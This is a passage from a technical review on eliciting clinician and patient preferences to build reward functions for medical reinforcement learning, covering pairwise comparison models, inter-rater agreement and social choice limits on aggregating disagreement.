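The nearest match is the glycemic risk index, a score for how well someone with diabetes controls their blood glucose. According to a review, *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes*, researchers collected 14-day glucose recordings from 225 adults on insulin and had 330 clinicians rank them by quality. Each clinician ranked only some of the recordings, which were distributed evenly among the clinicians. A statistical model then predicted the rankings from seven summary measures, such as mean glucose and the share of time spent very low. The index is a clinical value function in a loose sense, but the clinicians judged glucose rather than treatment, so it can rate a two-week period without indicating which insulin dose made it good or bad. The review also notes that nobody has yet established how well the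 index predicts long-term complications.

### Ranking whole patients in clinical trials

Trial statisticians asked for such rankings long before machine learning researchers did. A drug may prevent strokes and also cause side effects, and statisticians who measure both still have to judge the drug overall. In 1992 Follmann and colleagues described a procedure in which raters read a patient's clinical course and combine everything relevant into one assessment. *Blinded subjective rankings as a method of assessing treatment effect* (Brittain, Palensky and colleagues, 1997) tested the procedure on a large sample from a trial of blood-pressure treatment in older people. The raters did not know which treatment each patient had received.

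Follmann (2002), in *Regression analysis based on pairwise ordering of patients' clinical histories*, built a regression on pairs. For every two patients *i* and *j*, the data record whose history went better, and the model is

$$\ln\frac{P(i \succ j)}{1-P(i \succ j)} = \beta\cdot(x_i-x_j)$$

where *x* holds facts such as the assigned treatment. If *x* is 1 for the drug and 0 for placebo, a β of 0.5 means that a patient on the drug has the better history 62% of the time. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a linear score, put to a different use. In Follmann's version the score depends on what a patient received, so β measures whether the drug helped. In reward learning the score depends on what happened to the patient, and the weights describe what the judges count as going well.

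Follmann's records also differed in length, so each pair was compared only over the period for which both patients had follow-up. This rule could reverse the verdict on the two patients with sepsis. If A's record stopped on day 6, the comparison would exclude B's death on day 9.

Many trials now compare patients by a rule. Reed and Gouda (2025), in *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints*, explain the win ratio, which compares every treated patient with every control patient. The first comparison is on who died earlier, and if the pair ties, the next most important outcome is used. The win ratio is the treated group's wins divided by its losses. Desirability-of-outcome ranking (DOOR) leaves more to human judgement. Its designers list the states a patient could end up in, counting benefits and harms together, and rank them. Each trial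 patient then gets the rank of the state that fits. In both methods, people judge only once, when they set the order, and nobody reads individual records.

### What the judges see

The trajectories used in reinforcement learning contain too much for a clinician to read. One that records 48 measures every four hours for 72 hours contains 864 numbers, so a pair contains 1,728. Reed and Gouda report that discrete choice experiments, the standard survey in which people choose between invented health profiles, usually stop at four to seven attributes because respondents can't weigh more. The designer therefore has to shorten or summarise the record.

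A short segment, like the twelve hours of A and B, fits in a small table and keeps the order of events, but the judge has to guess what came next. Two judges who agree about everything in the segment may still disagree about the prognosis. An outcome profile, such as "home after nine days, on dialysis", needs no such guess, and patients can judge it as well as doctors can. But it yields a utility function over endings, so training a policy on it still requires working out which treatments led to which endings. Whole stays avoid both problems but take longer to read.

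Showing the treatments changes what a judge can express. A clinician who sees B's lactate fall but not the 45 µg/kg of vasopressor cannot object to the dose, so the answers will not reflect any preference for low doses. A clinician who does see it may judge the dose too high because colleagues would have given less. The fitted reward then reflects local custom, as it does in inverse reinforcement learning. Hiding the treatments suits a study of what patients should get out of care, while showing them suits a study of how well doctors provided it.

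Patients A and B differ in age, infection and severity, so a fair judge has to allow for all three, which isn't necessary when comparing two courses of treatment for the same patient. Simulators make such same-patient pairs easy to produce. Xu and colleagues had two programs treat each simulated patient and compared the results. A real patient receives only one course, so the designer has to pair patients who looked alike at the start or simulate the second course.

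In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) argue for simulating the treatment courses that judges compare. Their method uses patient records to train a model of how patients respond to treatment, then uses the model to generate both courses in each pair. This also means the hospital doesn't have to show judges confidential data. But the judges are then rating the model's predictions, and if the model is too optimistic about a drug, the drug will look good in every pair that includes it. To limit this, the method penalises courses that lead into states the records barely cover.

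The designer must also decide when two courses count as equal. Xu and colleagues first set survival as the only goal, so two courses with the same ending tied and contributed nothing to the fit. About 30% of their simulated cancer patients survived under the learned policies. At that rate, 58% of pairs would tie if the endings of the two courses were independent. Preferring the smaller tumour when both courses end in survival would still leave ties in the 49% of pairs where both end in death.

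When lesser outcomes break ties, they can end up deciding most of the comparisons. Reed and Gouda describe EMPULSE, a heart-failure trial that compared patients on death, then on heart-failure events, then on a symptom questionnaire, where a difference of five points or more counted as a win. Only 6.2% of patients died and 12.6% had a heart-failure event, so most pairs had to be compared on the questionnaire, which accounted for about two-thirds of the wins. The groups' average scores on it differed by 4.45 points, just short of what clinicians usually regard as important. A panel that compares intensive-care stays will face the same problem if most patients survive. Nearly all its answers will be about secondary outcomes, and there will be little data for learning how the reward should treat the rare deaths.

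### Clinicians, patients or both

In *A desirability of outcome ranking for adults with non-severe community-acquired pneumonia*, Finer, Pulia and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors and patients prefer the same outcomes. A group of physicians wrote nine short cases describing how a patient might be doing two weeks after coming to the emergency department with pneumonia. The cases varied in lingering symptoms, side effects of antibiotics, readmission and death. Twenty-five physicians from four specialties and 20 patients hospitalized with pneumonia ranked all nine from most to least desirable. Each ranking implies 36 pairwise comparisons, so the 45 rankings yielded 1,620 comparisons.

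The two groups' rankings differed significantly on seven of the nine cases. Physicians ranked mild breathlessness, a drug-resistant urinary infection, hospitalisation and death lower than patients did, while patients gave lower ranks to nausea and vomiting and to *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on. Both groups put death last overall, but three patients ranked it above some of the other outcomes. The study is small, and the patients read slightly different texts, with the jargon removed. Finer and colleagues combined the two sets of rankings and merged the cases whose ranks did not clearly differ, which left five levels. This produces a usable scale, but it can also hide the disagreement that the survey was designed to find.

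Such differences arise partly because clinicians read more into an event than its description contains. Reed and Gouda note that a clinician weighing a heart attack naturally includes the risk of dying from it later, while a patient may consider only the event. They also describe a survey of 1,028 patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, who repeatedly picked the most and least important event from short lists. The order of nine events was consistent across age, sex and race, but the weights varied by sex and race. A reward function depends on the weights, so agreement on the order doesn't justify using one group's answers for everyone.

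Latent-utility Q-learning gives each patient their own weights. Zitovsky, Wilson and Kosorok (2023), in *A Flexible Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Into Q-Learning*, designed it around a trial of treatments for chronic low back pain that expects at least 600 patients. Patients answer 12 either-or questions, each offering two sets of outcomes, and rank the outcomes by importance. They also rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7 after each of two treatment periods. The method assumes that every patient has a hidden set of weights *E*, adding up to 1, and that the utility of the outcomes *Y* is

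$$U = E_1Y_1 + E_2Y_2 + E_3Y_3$$

for pain, cognition and fatigue, all scored so that higher is better. A statistical model links the hidden weights to the questionnaire answers, and a separate regression predicts the three outcomes under each treatment. Multiplying the expected weights by the predicted outcomes gives the expected utility of each treatment in the second period. The method picks the best of these, then works backwards to the first period and chooses the treatment that leads to the highest utility if the second choice is also the best one. This backward calculation is Q-learning.

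Suppose the regression predicts scores of 8, 4 and 4 with a drug and 6, 7 and 6 with exercise. A patient with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, who cares mostly about pain, gets a utility of 7.2 from the drug and 6.1 from exercise. A patient with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 gets 5.2 from the drug and 6.5 from exercise, so should exercise.

Zitovsky and colleagues explain why maximising reported satisfaction can go wrong. If patients say they are satisfied whenever their utility exceeds some threshold, training a policy on those reports rewards getting people just over the threshold and gives no credit for any benefit beyond it. Their own method assumes that, given everything on record, a patient's weights contain no further information about which treatment they get or how they respond to it. A patient who dreads drowsiness because drugs have always made them drowsy would violate this assumption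 if the earlier episodes weren't in the record.

*Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (Zhong and Wang, 2026) also lets the weights change during treatment. Its example is a student with epilepsy who gives up driving to keep a clear head for university, then reverses the choice after moving to the suburbs. The method balances efficacy against toxicity, re-estimates that balance from a questionnaire at each stage, and produces a decision tree that a doctor can read. Both methods have been tested only on simulated patients.

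A panel of clinicians usually yields one reward function for everybody, whereas these methods yield one per patient. The two can complement each other because patients know how much nausea they would accept for a faster recovery, and clinicians know whether a dose was reasonable at hour 4. *PiPrO* combines patients' and physicians' scores using a single weight that sets how much each group counts towards a prediction. In its simulations, the weight moved towards physicians as patients' feedback became noisier, and towards patients as physicians' feedback became more biased. Because the same weight applies to every question, it can't let patients decide about side effects and clinicians decide about dosing.

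### Judging what a whole policy achieves

A heart-transplant study went furthest in showing respondents outcomes rather than decisions. Surveys on organ allocation usually ask which of two patients should receive the organ. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) object that this confuses means with ends. They asked people what the allocation system as a whole should achieve, then used a computer to find the rules. Each question showed two options, each described by six outcomes. In one pair, Option A gained 9.7 years of life per donor heart, and 53.5% of untransplanted patients survived a year on the waiting list. Under Option B, the figures were 10.4 years and 67.4%, but fewer patients from disadvantaged communities received transplants. Respondents could choose A, B or "too close to call".

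The method assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the six results and uses each answer to rule out weights. With two results on a scale from 0 to 1, let *w* be the weight on life-years and 1 − *w* the weight on waiting-list survival. Someone who prefers the profile (0.5, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.3) must have a *w* below 0.57, because above that the second profile would score higher. The algorithm then chooses a question that splits the remaining range near its middle. With six results the remaining weights form a region instead of a range, and the algorithm cuts through its centre for up to 30 questions. This can stall, so a second phase starts from a fine grid of millions of possible profiles. The respondent sorts a small sample of them through further comparisons, and the algorithm deletes every profile that the answers rule out as the person's favourite, then infers the weights from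 the last one left.

Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the survey, answering between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 40. People who gave up stopped after about eight. The average weights were 0.37 for life-years, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, 0.12 for the transplant rate, 0.10 for the transplant rate of biologically disadvantaged patients, 0.09 for that of socio-economically disadvantaged patients, and 0.04 for transport distance. Each respondent then answered ten more randomly chosen questions. Their fitted weights predicted 76% of these answers, or 80% when the 12 answers of "too close to call" were excluded. Thirteen people had explained their choices in writing, and Zilberstein and colleagues also gave these explanations to language models. The models predicted at most 79% of those people's answers, compared with 82% for the weighted sum.

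Reed and Gouda warn that an investigator can make an attribute look more important by showing a wider range of values for it. The heart-transplant study rescaled every result to run from 0 to 1, so its weight of 0.04 on distance means that going from one end of the range of distances to the other matters little. A wider range would have given distance a larger weight.

The researchers then trained an allocation policy on the average weights and tested it on American waiting-list data from April to December 2019. The current policy achieved 66% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, and the trained policy achieved 95%. A simple rule that ignores the weights and gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life-years achieved 92%. Most of the improvement therefore came from prioritizing life-years, and the survey's finer distinctions accounted for about 8% of it. Those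 distinctions mattered most for fairness. Under the trained policy, 66% of patients from disadvantaged communities received a transplant, compared with 61% under the simple rule.

Asking about outcomes works here because each profile averages thousands of patients, so luck cancels out. A single patient's outcome can depend on luck. To use this method, a hospital would have to ask clinicians about the results of treating a thousand patients like B under each of two policies, and it would need a reliable model to calculate those results.

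### Which pairs to ask about, and how many

Most pairs add little information, because the current reward function already predicts the clinician's answer. Active selection picks the pairs whose answers would change the reward function the most. The simplest version, uncertainty sampling, trains several reward models on different resamples of the answers so far and selects the pair on which their predictions differ most.

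Pace and colleagues argue that this still wastes questions. It may settle how bad two terrible treatments are relative to each other, which no sensible policy needs to know. Their alternative works as follows:

1. Fit several reward models to the answers so far, and compute the best policy under each.
2. Find the two policies whose results the models disagree about most.
3. Simulate a course of treatment under each policy and ask the judge which is better.
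4. Refit the models and repeat.

In a simple grid world, reaching a policy within 20 points of the best on a 100-point scale took 105 comparisons with randomly chosen pairs, 66 with uncertainty sampling and 49 with the new method. In a sepsis simulator, the new method needed 225 comparisons and uncertainty sampling needed 642. The answers came from the simulator's reward, so these figures don't account for clinicians getting tired, disagreeing or misreading cases.

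Good medical records reduce the number of comparisons needed. Pace and colleagues show that this number grows as 1/(ε − ε_T)², where ε is the acceptable shortfall of the final policy and ε_T is the part caused by errors in the model of how patients respond. If the acceptable shortfall is 20 points, a model whose errors cause 15 of them requires four times as many comparisons as one whose errors cause 10. Once the model's errors cause all 20, no number of comparisons is guaranteed to be enough.

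The more a method for selecting questions relies on each answer, the more a wrong answer harms the result. Zilberstein and colleagues compared their algorithm with one that comes close to the theoretical minimum number of questions. The two needed about the same number when answers were perfect, but with noisy answers theirs had 30% less error. Clinicians will sometimes misread a chart, so a few redundant questions are worth asking.

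A small panel can supply a few hundred comparisons. The table assumes five clinicians who each give four hours, and the times per pair are guesses that a pilot study should replace.

| Material | Minutes per pair | Judgements | Different pairs, if three clinicians judge each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome profiles | 1 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Twelve-hour segments | 3 | 400 | 133 |
| Whole stays | 10 | 120 | 40 |

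At three minutes per comparison, the panel could complete the 225 comparisons from the sepsis simulator (11 hours) but not the 642 (32 hours). The heart-transplant study used about 40 answers for six weights. If the number of answers grew in proportion to the number of weights, a linear reward on 48 measures would take about 320. No method can do much better than proportional growth, and the guarantee for that study's algorithm allows the number of answers to grow with the square of the number of weights, to about 2,600. A panel of this size should therefore choose a handful of measures in advance, and it could not answer enough comparisons to train a neural network over the full record.

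### Wording, display and training

The answers also depend on how the question is asked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the van-driving game from the regret experiments to test whether they could move people towards judging by summed reward or by regret, without changing what those people valued.

In their first experiment, some subjects saw each drive's summed reward on the screen, some saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told the first two groups to use the number, but the preferences of both shifted clearly towards it (p < 0.01, with about 40 subjects per group), and the reward functions fitted to their answers led to near-optimal driving more often at most sample sizes. A hospital can't display the true reward, because that is what it is trying to learn. But it will display some information, and if clinicians see a SOFA score in bold above each trajectory, their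 preferences may well drift towards that score, in which case the fitted reward would reproduce a scale the hospital already had.

A second experiment taught subjects to calculate either summed reward or regret, then asked for their preferences without displaying the quantity. Each group had ten subjects, and both groups' preferences again shifted as intended. However, reward functions fitted to the preferences of subjects trained on summed reward performed worse than those fitted to untrained subjects' preferences. The researchers attribute this to what summed-reward comparisons leave undetermined. When the subjects moved on to a different game, training on summed reward still had an effect, but training on regret did not. Subjects trained on regret also reported more trouble concentrating, so fatigue from a long course in decision theory may make it harder for clinicians to apply what they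 learned.

Changing only the question's wording is easy, and it can shift the answers. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved answers slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path showed better decision-making moved them towards regret, but by an amount that chance could explain. Each group had nine subjects. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people count good and bad luck. This moved answers significantly towards regret, which excludes luck, so designers can't assume that people will understand a question as intended.

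"Who did better over these twelve hours?" and "Whose doctors made better decisions?" may well get opposite answers for A and B. If the question is only "Which went better?", each clinician can read it either way, and the data won't record which reading they chose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people change their answers when they know the answers will train a machine, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it the norms they would like it to have. Clinicians who compare treatments for a future treatment program will know that their answers will train it.

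## Handling noise and disagreement among clinicians

Suppose four clinicians compare Patients A and B, and three of them say that A's treatment went better. The fourth may have chosen B for any of these reasons:

- a slip, such as reading the wrong column of the table
- indecision, on a pair so close that the same clinician might choose A next week
- different values, such as caring more about prompt treatment than about how ill the patient still is
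- different information, such as knowing how rarely an 81-year-old with a perforated bowel improves this fast

Collecting more answers and averaging them works well when conflicts come from slips or indecision. It works badly when clinicians hold different values, because the larger group overrules the smaller one, and when they have different information, because a lone dissenter may be right by knowing something the others don't. Whoever fits the reward function therefore needs to know which kinds of conflict the data contain.

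### Telling the causes apart

Showing clinicians some pairs twice, a few days apart and with left and right swapped, reveals slips and indecision. A reversal on an obvious pair was probably a slip, while a reversal on a close pair suggests indecision. A clinician who has different values or different information will usually disagree with the others both times. Giving everyone the missing information and asking again can distinguish these two causes, because only the disagreement due to information should disappear.

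Cycles, where a clinician prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, are another warning sign because no single return can produce them. Someone who answers at random produces a cycle in a quarter of triples, so a rate near 25% suggests guessing. But a careful clinician can also produce cycles by putting one goal before another, as in the LORI model.

Pooled answers can form a cycle even when every clinician is consistent. Suppose three clinicians rank three courses of treatment as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes such patterns, known as Condorcet cycles, as a basic obstacle to ranking by majority. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these answers gives all three courses the same return, as if the clinicians were indifferent.

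Researchers usually report agreement between clinicians as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same mix of answers at random. Two clinicians who each choose the left-hand patient half the time and agree on 80% of pairs have a kappa of 0.6. If each chose the left-hand patient 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of −0.11. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale, and Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters. Verbal labels for kappa are less useful than the numbers because they differ between scales. A kappa of 0.5 is "weak" on the scale used in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision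 making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) and "moderate" on another common scale.

### How far experts agree

The best evidence that comparisons can reduce disagreement comes from research on retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies in which retinal blood vessels grow abnormally. Doctors look for "plus disease", in which the vessels are so wide and twisted that the baby probably needs treatment. For *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016) asked six experts to classify 34 images as plus, pre-plus or normal, and to compare the images in pairs. They then used the Elo method to turn each expert's comparisons into a ranking.

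When experts assigned images to categories, their average weighted kappa was only 0.27 (range 0.06 to 0.63), but their rankings correlated at 0.84 on average (range 0.74 to 0.93). On a larger set of 100 images, the rankings of experts and less experienced graders correlated at 0.97.

Kappa and correlation are on different scales, so these figures don't show that comparisons are three times as reliable. Two experts could put ten images in exactly the same order of severity, yet one might diagnose plus disease in the worst seven and the other in only the worst three. They would agree on six images, giving a kappa of 0.31, although their rankings would correlate perfectly. A companion paper, also called *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2016), concludes that the experts did set different cut-off points on a continuous scale. Comparisons remove this source of disagreement because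 they require no cut-off. Each position in a ranking also rests on several comparisons, so errors partly cancel out, whereas a category rests on a single judgment.

The advantage may be smaller for courses of treatment. Experts comparing retinal vessels mostly agree on what "worse" means, but clinicians comparing Patients A and B may disagree about whether lactate, organ failure or the size of the dose matters most. Leaving out the cut-off doesn't resolve that disagreement.

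Measured agreement in acute care is low. Sylolypavan and colleagues studied 11 intensive-care consultants at one Glasgow hospital who had rated the same 60 cases from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), using six measurements per case. Agreement among the consultants was 0.383 by Fleiss' kappa. The researchers then trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran the 11 models on 2,600 records from another dataset, where the average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255. Agreement between the models was lower on patients about to leave intensive care alive (0.174) than on patients about to die (0.267).

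Treatment decisions vary too. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians given identical information about six simulated sepsis patients prescribed widely different doses of fluid and vasopressor. They changed their prescription in 46% of trials after seeing a computer's suggestion, so many of the initial choices were not firmly held.

Agreement among clinicians can depend heavily on their experience. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* asked doctors to identify heart attacks caused by a blocked artery from electrocardiograms. Fleiss' kappa was 0.399 among five emergency specialists and 0.086 among five residents, and the residents' figure was statistically compatible with chance. Adding junior doctors to a panel to get more comparisons may therefore add mostly noise.

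### How consistent one physician is

Disagreement between experts is hard to interpret without knowing how often each expert contradicts their own earlier judgments. In *Automated diagnosis of plus disease in retinopathy of prematurity* (Sharafi, Ebrahimiadib et al., 2024), three experts labeled 76 retinal images as plus or not plus, twice within ten days. Each expert's kappa with their own earlier labels was between 0.63 and 0.74, and kappa between experts ranged from 0.50 to 0.71.

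The experts contradicted themselves on about 15% of the images and one another on about 20%. Experts with no lasting differences would contradict one another as often as themselves, so about three-quarters of the disagreement between these experts would have occurred even without such differences. The true share may be higher, because the experts could have remembered some images from the first session, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

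Sharafi, Ebrahimiadib and colleagues (2025) used five grades and four experts in *SmartPlus*, a later study from the same hospital. They report weighted kappas of 0.42 to 0.63 and again attribute the variation to different cut-offs.

A clinician can be consistent and still be wrong. Al-Roubaie (2026), in *Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Comparative Assessment*, tested one junior clinician on 90 eye photographs, 80 of which showed diabetic eye disease. The clinician graded each photograph directly and judged 3,000 pairs, doing both tasks twice. When grading directly, the clinician labelled all 90 eyes as diseased both times, including the ten healthy ones. The comparisons identified eight of the healthy eyes in the first round and all ten in the second. Al-Roubaie concludes that comparisons were more repeatable, but for telling healthy eyes from diseased ones, direct grading was perfectly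 repeatable and wrong about every healthy eye. No pair contained two eyes of the same grade, so the study left out the closest comparisons.

Hospital records are a poor substitute for asking a clinician the same question twice. Suppose a doctor prescribes a statin to one patient but not to another who looks the same on paper. Benani, Meneton and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying intra-physician variability in clinical decision making*, point out that prescriptions alone can't show whether the doctor was inconsistent or saw something the record omits. Using 10,000 simulated patients and 20 simulated physicians, they tested methods that match similar patients and count conflicting decisions. The methods estimated conflict rates of 11% to 24% for physicians who followed the treatment rule perfectly, even though the records contained every relevant variable. This happened because matched patients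 were similar overall but sometimes fell on opposite sides of the treatment threshold. Showing a clinician the same pair of trajectories twice avoids this problem because the two questions are identical.

### What the noise models assume

The basic Bradley–Terry model has one sensitivity parameter, α, for all judges. It assumes that judges share one reward function, that they err at the same rate on any given pair, and that they err more often on pairs with close returns. A study of breast biopsies gives some support to the last assumption. Pathologists' agreement was 75% overall but 48% on borderline cases (cited in Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*).

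A common extension gives each judge a separate sensitivity, α. Careful judges get a higher α, so their answers affect the reward more. The model still assumes that all judges share the same values and differ only in reliability. If 60% of a panel always choose A and 40% always choose B, the best fit with non-negative sensitivities ranks A first and gives the dissenters a sensitivity of zero, so their answers have no influence even if they chose carefully.

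Repeating pairs could distinguish unreliable judges from dissenters, but this takes many repeats. If a panel of five uses 40 of its 400 judgements on repeats, each clinician gets eight. Even pooling all 40 would estimate a 15% reversal rate only to within about 11 percentage points either way.

Another approach assumes a fixed error rate ε, the probability that a judge gives the opposite of the intended answer on any pair:

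$$P'(A \succ B) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(A \succ B) + \varepsilon\,P(B \succ A)$$

The error rate limits the damage from careless answers on obvious pairs, which distort the basic model most. If the model gives the chosen answer a probability of only 0.1%, that answer adds 6.9 to the loss without an error rate, and its pull on the weights is 0.999, almost the maximum. With ε = 5%, it adds 3.0 and the pull falls to 0.018, so the fit in effect treats the answer as a slip. An ε of about 8% would explain the 15% of labels that the retinopathy experts reversed, but only if errors were equally likely on every image, and borderline images probably produced more of them. The model also can't represent a consistent bias, such as a habit of favouring lower doses.

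In repeated labelling, several judges compare the same pair. If each judge errs independently on 20% of pairs, the majority vote is wrong on about 10% of pairs with three judges and 6% with five. The extra answers don't help if all the judges misread the same ambiguous chart. Sylolypavan and colleagues found that majority voting consistently led to suboptimal models. They got better results in most cases by first dropping consultants whose ratings a model could not reproduce well from the six measurements. But that rule favours judges who follow a simple formula and could exclude a consultant who combines the measurements in a more sophisticated way.

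The fit should also use each clinician's vote on a pair rather than the majority label. A 3–2 split suggests a closer pair than a 5–0 vote, and the majority label discards that difference.

### When the majority and the average disagree

None of these remedies resolves cases where clinicians really want different things. Suppose 60% of clinicians score A's treatment at 1 and B's at 0, while 40% score A's at 0 and B's at 4. B has the higher average score, 1.6 to A's 0.6, but most clinicians prefer A. If everyone answers without error, the Bradley–Terry fit sets A's return above B's by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

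The result can change if the judges make mistakes. The table assumes that each judge's answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula with that judge's own scores.

| Judges' sensitivity α | 60% group chooses A | 40% group chooses A | All judges choose A | Fit ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2% | 45% | B |
| 2 | 88% | under 0.1% | 53% | A |
| No errors | 100% | 0% | 60% | A |

At a sensitivity of α = 1, the larger group's preference is so weak that it often chooses the option it likes less, while the smaller group almost never does. These error rates reflect how strongly each group feels, so B wins. Above a sensitivity of about 1.6, A wins. More careful judges thus move the fitted ranking away from the ranking by average score. Halpern and colleagues report a related general theorem. They measure loss as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility achieved.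 For a Bradley–Terry fit, the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to the judges' sensitivity. For any method that gets one comparison per judge, it grows at least about half as fast.

Error-free answers show which option a clinician prefers but not how strongly. If the 40% scored B at 0.5 instead of 4, B's average would be 0.2 and A would be better on average too, but every answer would be the same. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average score from comparisons in such cases, even with unlimited data.

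They call the cause hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judge's answer but isn't an input to the reward function. Examples include the judge's identity, mood, and goal, and facts about the patient that the judge knew but the record lacks. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the fitted ranking still matches the average. Ordinary slips and indecision therefore need not distort the ranking if there are enough answers, but a group that feels strongly about particular treatments can.

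Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an option would win against other options drawn at random. They assume that the reward function can give each option any score and that all pairs are equally likely to be compared.

The Borda count depends on which other options are in the data. For example, we could add a treatment course C that is almost the same as B but includes one more day on a ventilator. The 60% of judges who prefer A to B now rank the courses A-B-C, and the 40% who prefer B to A rank them B-C-A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, for a Borda count of 0.6. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for a count of 0.7. No judge changed their mind about A and B, but the fit now puts B first and predicts that 58% of judges prefer B to A, even though 60% prefer A.

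Halpern and colleagues discuss this sensitivity to near-duplicates and a remedy that gives less weight to options with many similar alternatives. Hospital records contain many near-duplicates because most patients with a given condition get similar care. The remedy requires a measure of how similar two options are, so someone would have to decide which differences between patients' trajectories matter.

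Whether B *should* win is a separate question. Averaging the scores assumes that one clinician's 4 means four times as much as another's 1, which no set of comparisons can establish. It also matters why the 40% feel strongly. B has a good claim to win if they recognise a risk of permanent kidney damage that the others overlooked, but not if they are defending the way their own unit treats sepsis.

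### Limits from social choice theory

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, shows that no method of combining rankings fully avoids such problems. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises Arrow's theorem, which states that with at least three options, no method based on rankings alone can meet a natural set of fairness and rationality conditions. One condition is that no single judge decides everything. Another is that the collective order of A and B depends only on how the judges order A and B. The Borda count violates this second condition, which is how C could reverse the order of A and B. The theorem covers only rankings, so information about how strongly judges feel can offer a way around it.

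The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if at least three options can win and no single voter controls the result, any deterministic voting rule sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences. In the example, the 60% can restore A to first place by pretending to prefer C to B. A keeps its count of 0.6, while B falls to 0.4 and C gets 0.5. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have this incentive whenever their answers train a shared model. Clinicians on a research panel may have little to gain from misreporting, but those whose own unit will be scored by the resulting function do have something to gain.

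If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the fitted reward can rank B above A even when every clinician prefers A. Because the same weights apply to all pairs, many comparisons with large differences can determine the weights and reverse a pair that differs only slightly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof of this for Bradley–Terry and a wide class of other losses. These methods can also fail to reproduce the majority's ranking when a weighted sum could have expressed it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an alternative fitting algorithm that fails in both ways less often than linear Bradley–Terry, including on data with cycles. Anyone who fits a linear reward can at least check whether it contradicts the panel's unanimous answers.

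Some methods do not pick a single winner. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that a policy that always makes the same choice can't represent a population without a consensus. One alternative is to choose at random among the options in a cycle, with probabilities set so that no other choice would beat the result by majority on average. For the three clinicians who ranked A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a third of the patients would get each treatment. Clinical trials randomise in much the same way when experts are divided, but randomising would be hard to justify in routine care.

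### Keeping groups of judges apart

A mixture model assumes that the panel contains a few groups, each with its own reward function. Fitting starts with a rough guess at each group's reward. It then estimates the probability that each judge belongs to each group, refits every group's reward with the judges weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Suppose a judge has given five answers, each with a probability of 70% under group 1's reward and 40% under group 2's. If the groups are equally large, the judge belongs to group 1 with probability 0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.4⁵) = 94%.

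Telling disagreement from noise requires several answers per judge and a record of who gave them. Halpern and colleagues explain why one answer each isn't enough. If half of all judges choose the faster recovery and half the lower dose, everyone may be indifferent, or there may be two firmly opposed camps. If each judge then answers a second question about the same trade-off, indifferent judges give matching answers half the time, while members of the two camps always do. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per judge are enough in theory to identify the groups. Clinical panels usually have few judges who each answer many questions, which suits this method, though five clinicians can hardly reveal the groups in a whole profession.

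Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a method that needs no record of who answered. It gives each option a mean score μ and a spread σ, and replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread marks an option on which hidden context matters. The researchers tested the method on comparisons of chatbot answers, half of which judged helpfulness and half harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The share of variation that the visible features explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the mixture. The method thus detected that the data combined two standards. In a hospital, a large spread would identify treatments that the panel should discuss before anyone trains a policy to recommend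 them. It doesn't reveal whether the judges differ in values or in information.

The single weight that *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* uses to balance patients against physicians illustrates another difficulty. The paper's simulations covered 10,000 scenarios, each with one true outcome, such as whether a patient takes a prescribed medicine. For each scenario, a small neural network made one prediction from a patient-oriented description and another from a physician-oriented one. Simulated patients gave feedback on every scenario, and each answer had a fixed probability of being flipped. Simulated physicians gave feedback on a random subset and leaned towards predicting that patients would take the medicine. The program received a reward when its prediction agreed with the feedback, and it adjusted the weight to increase its reward.

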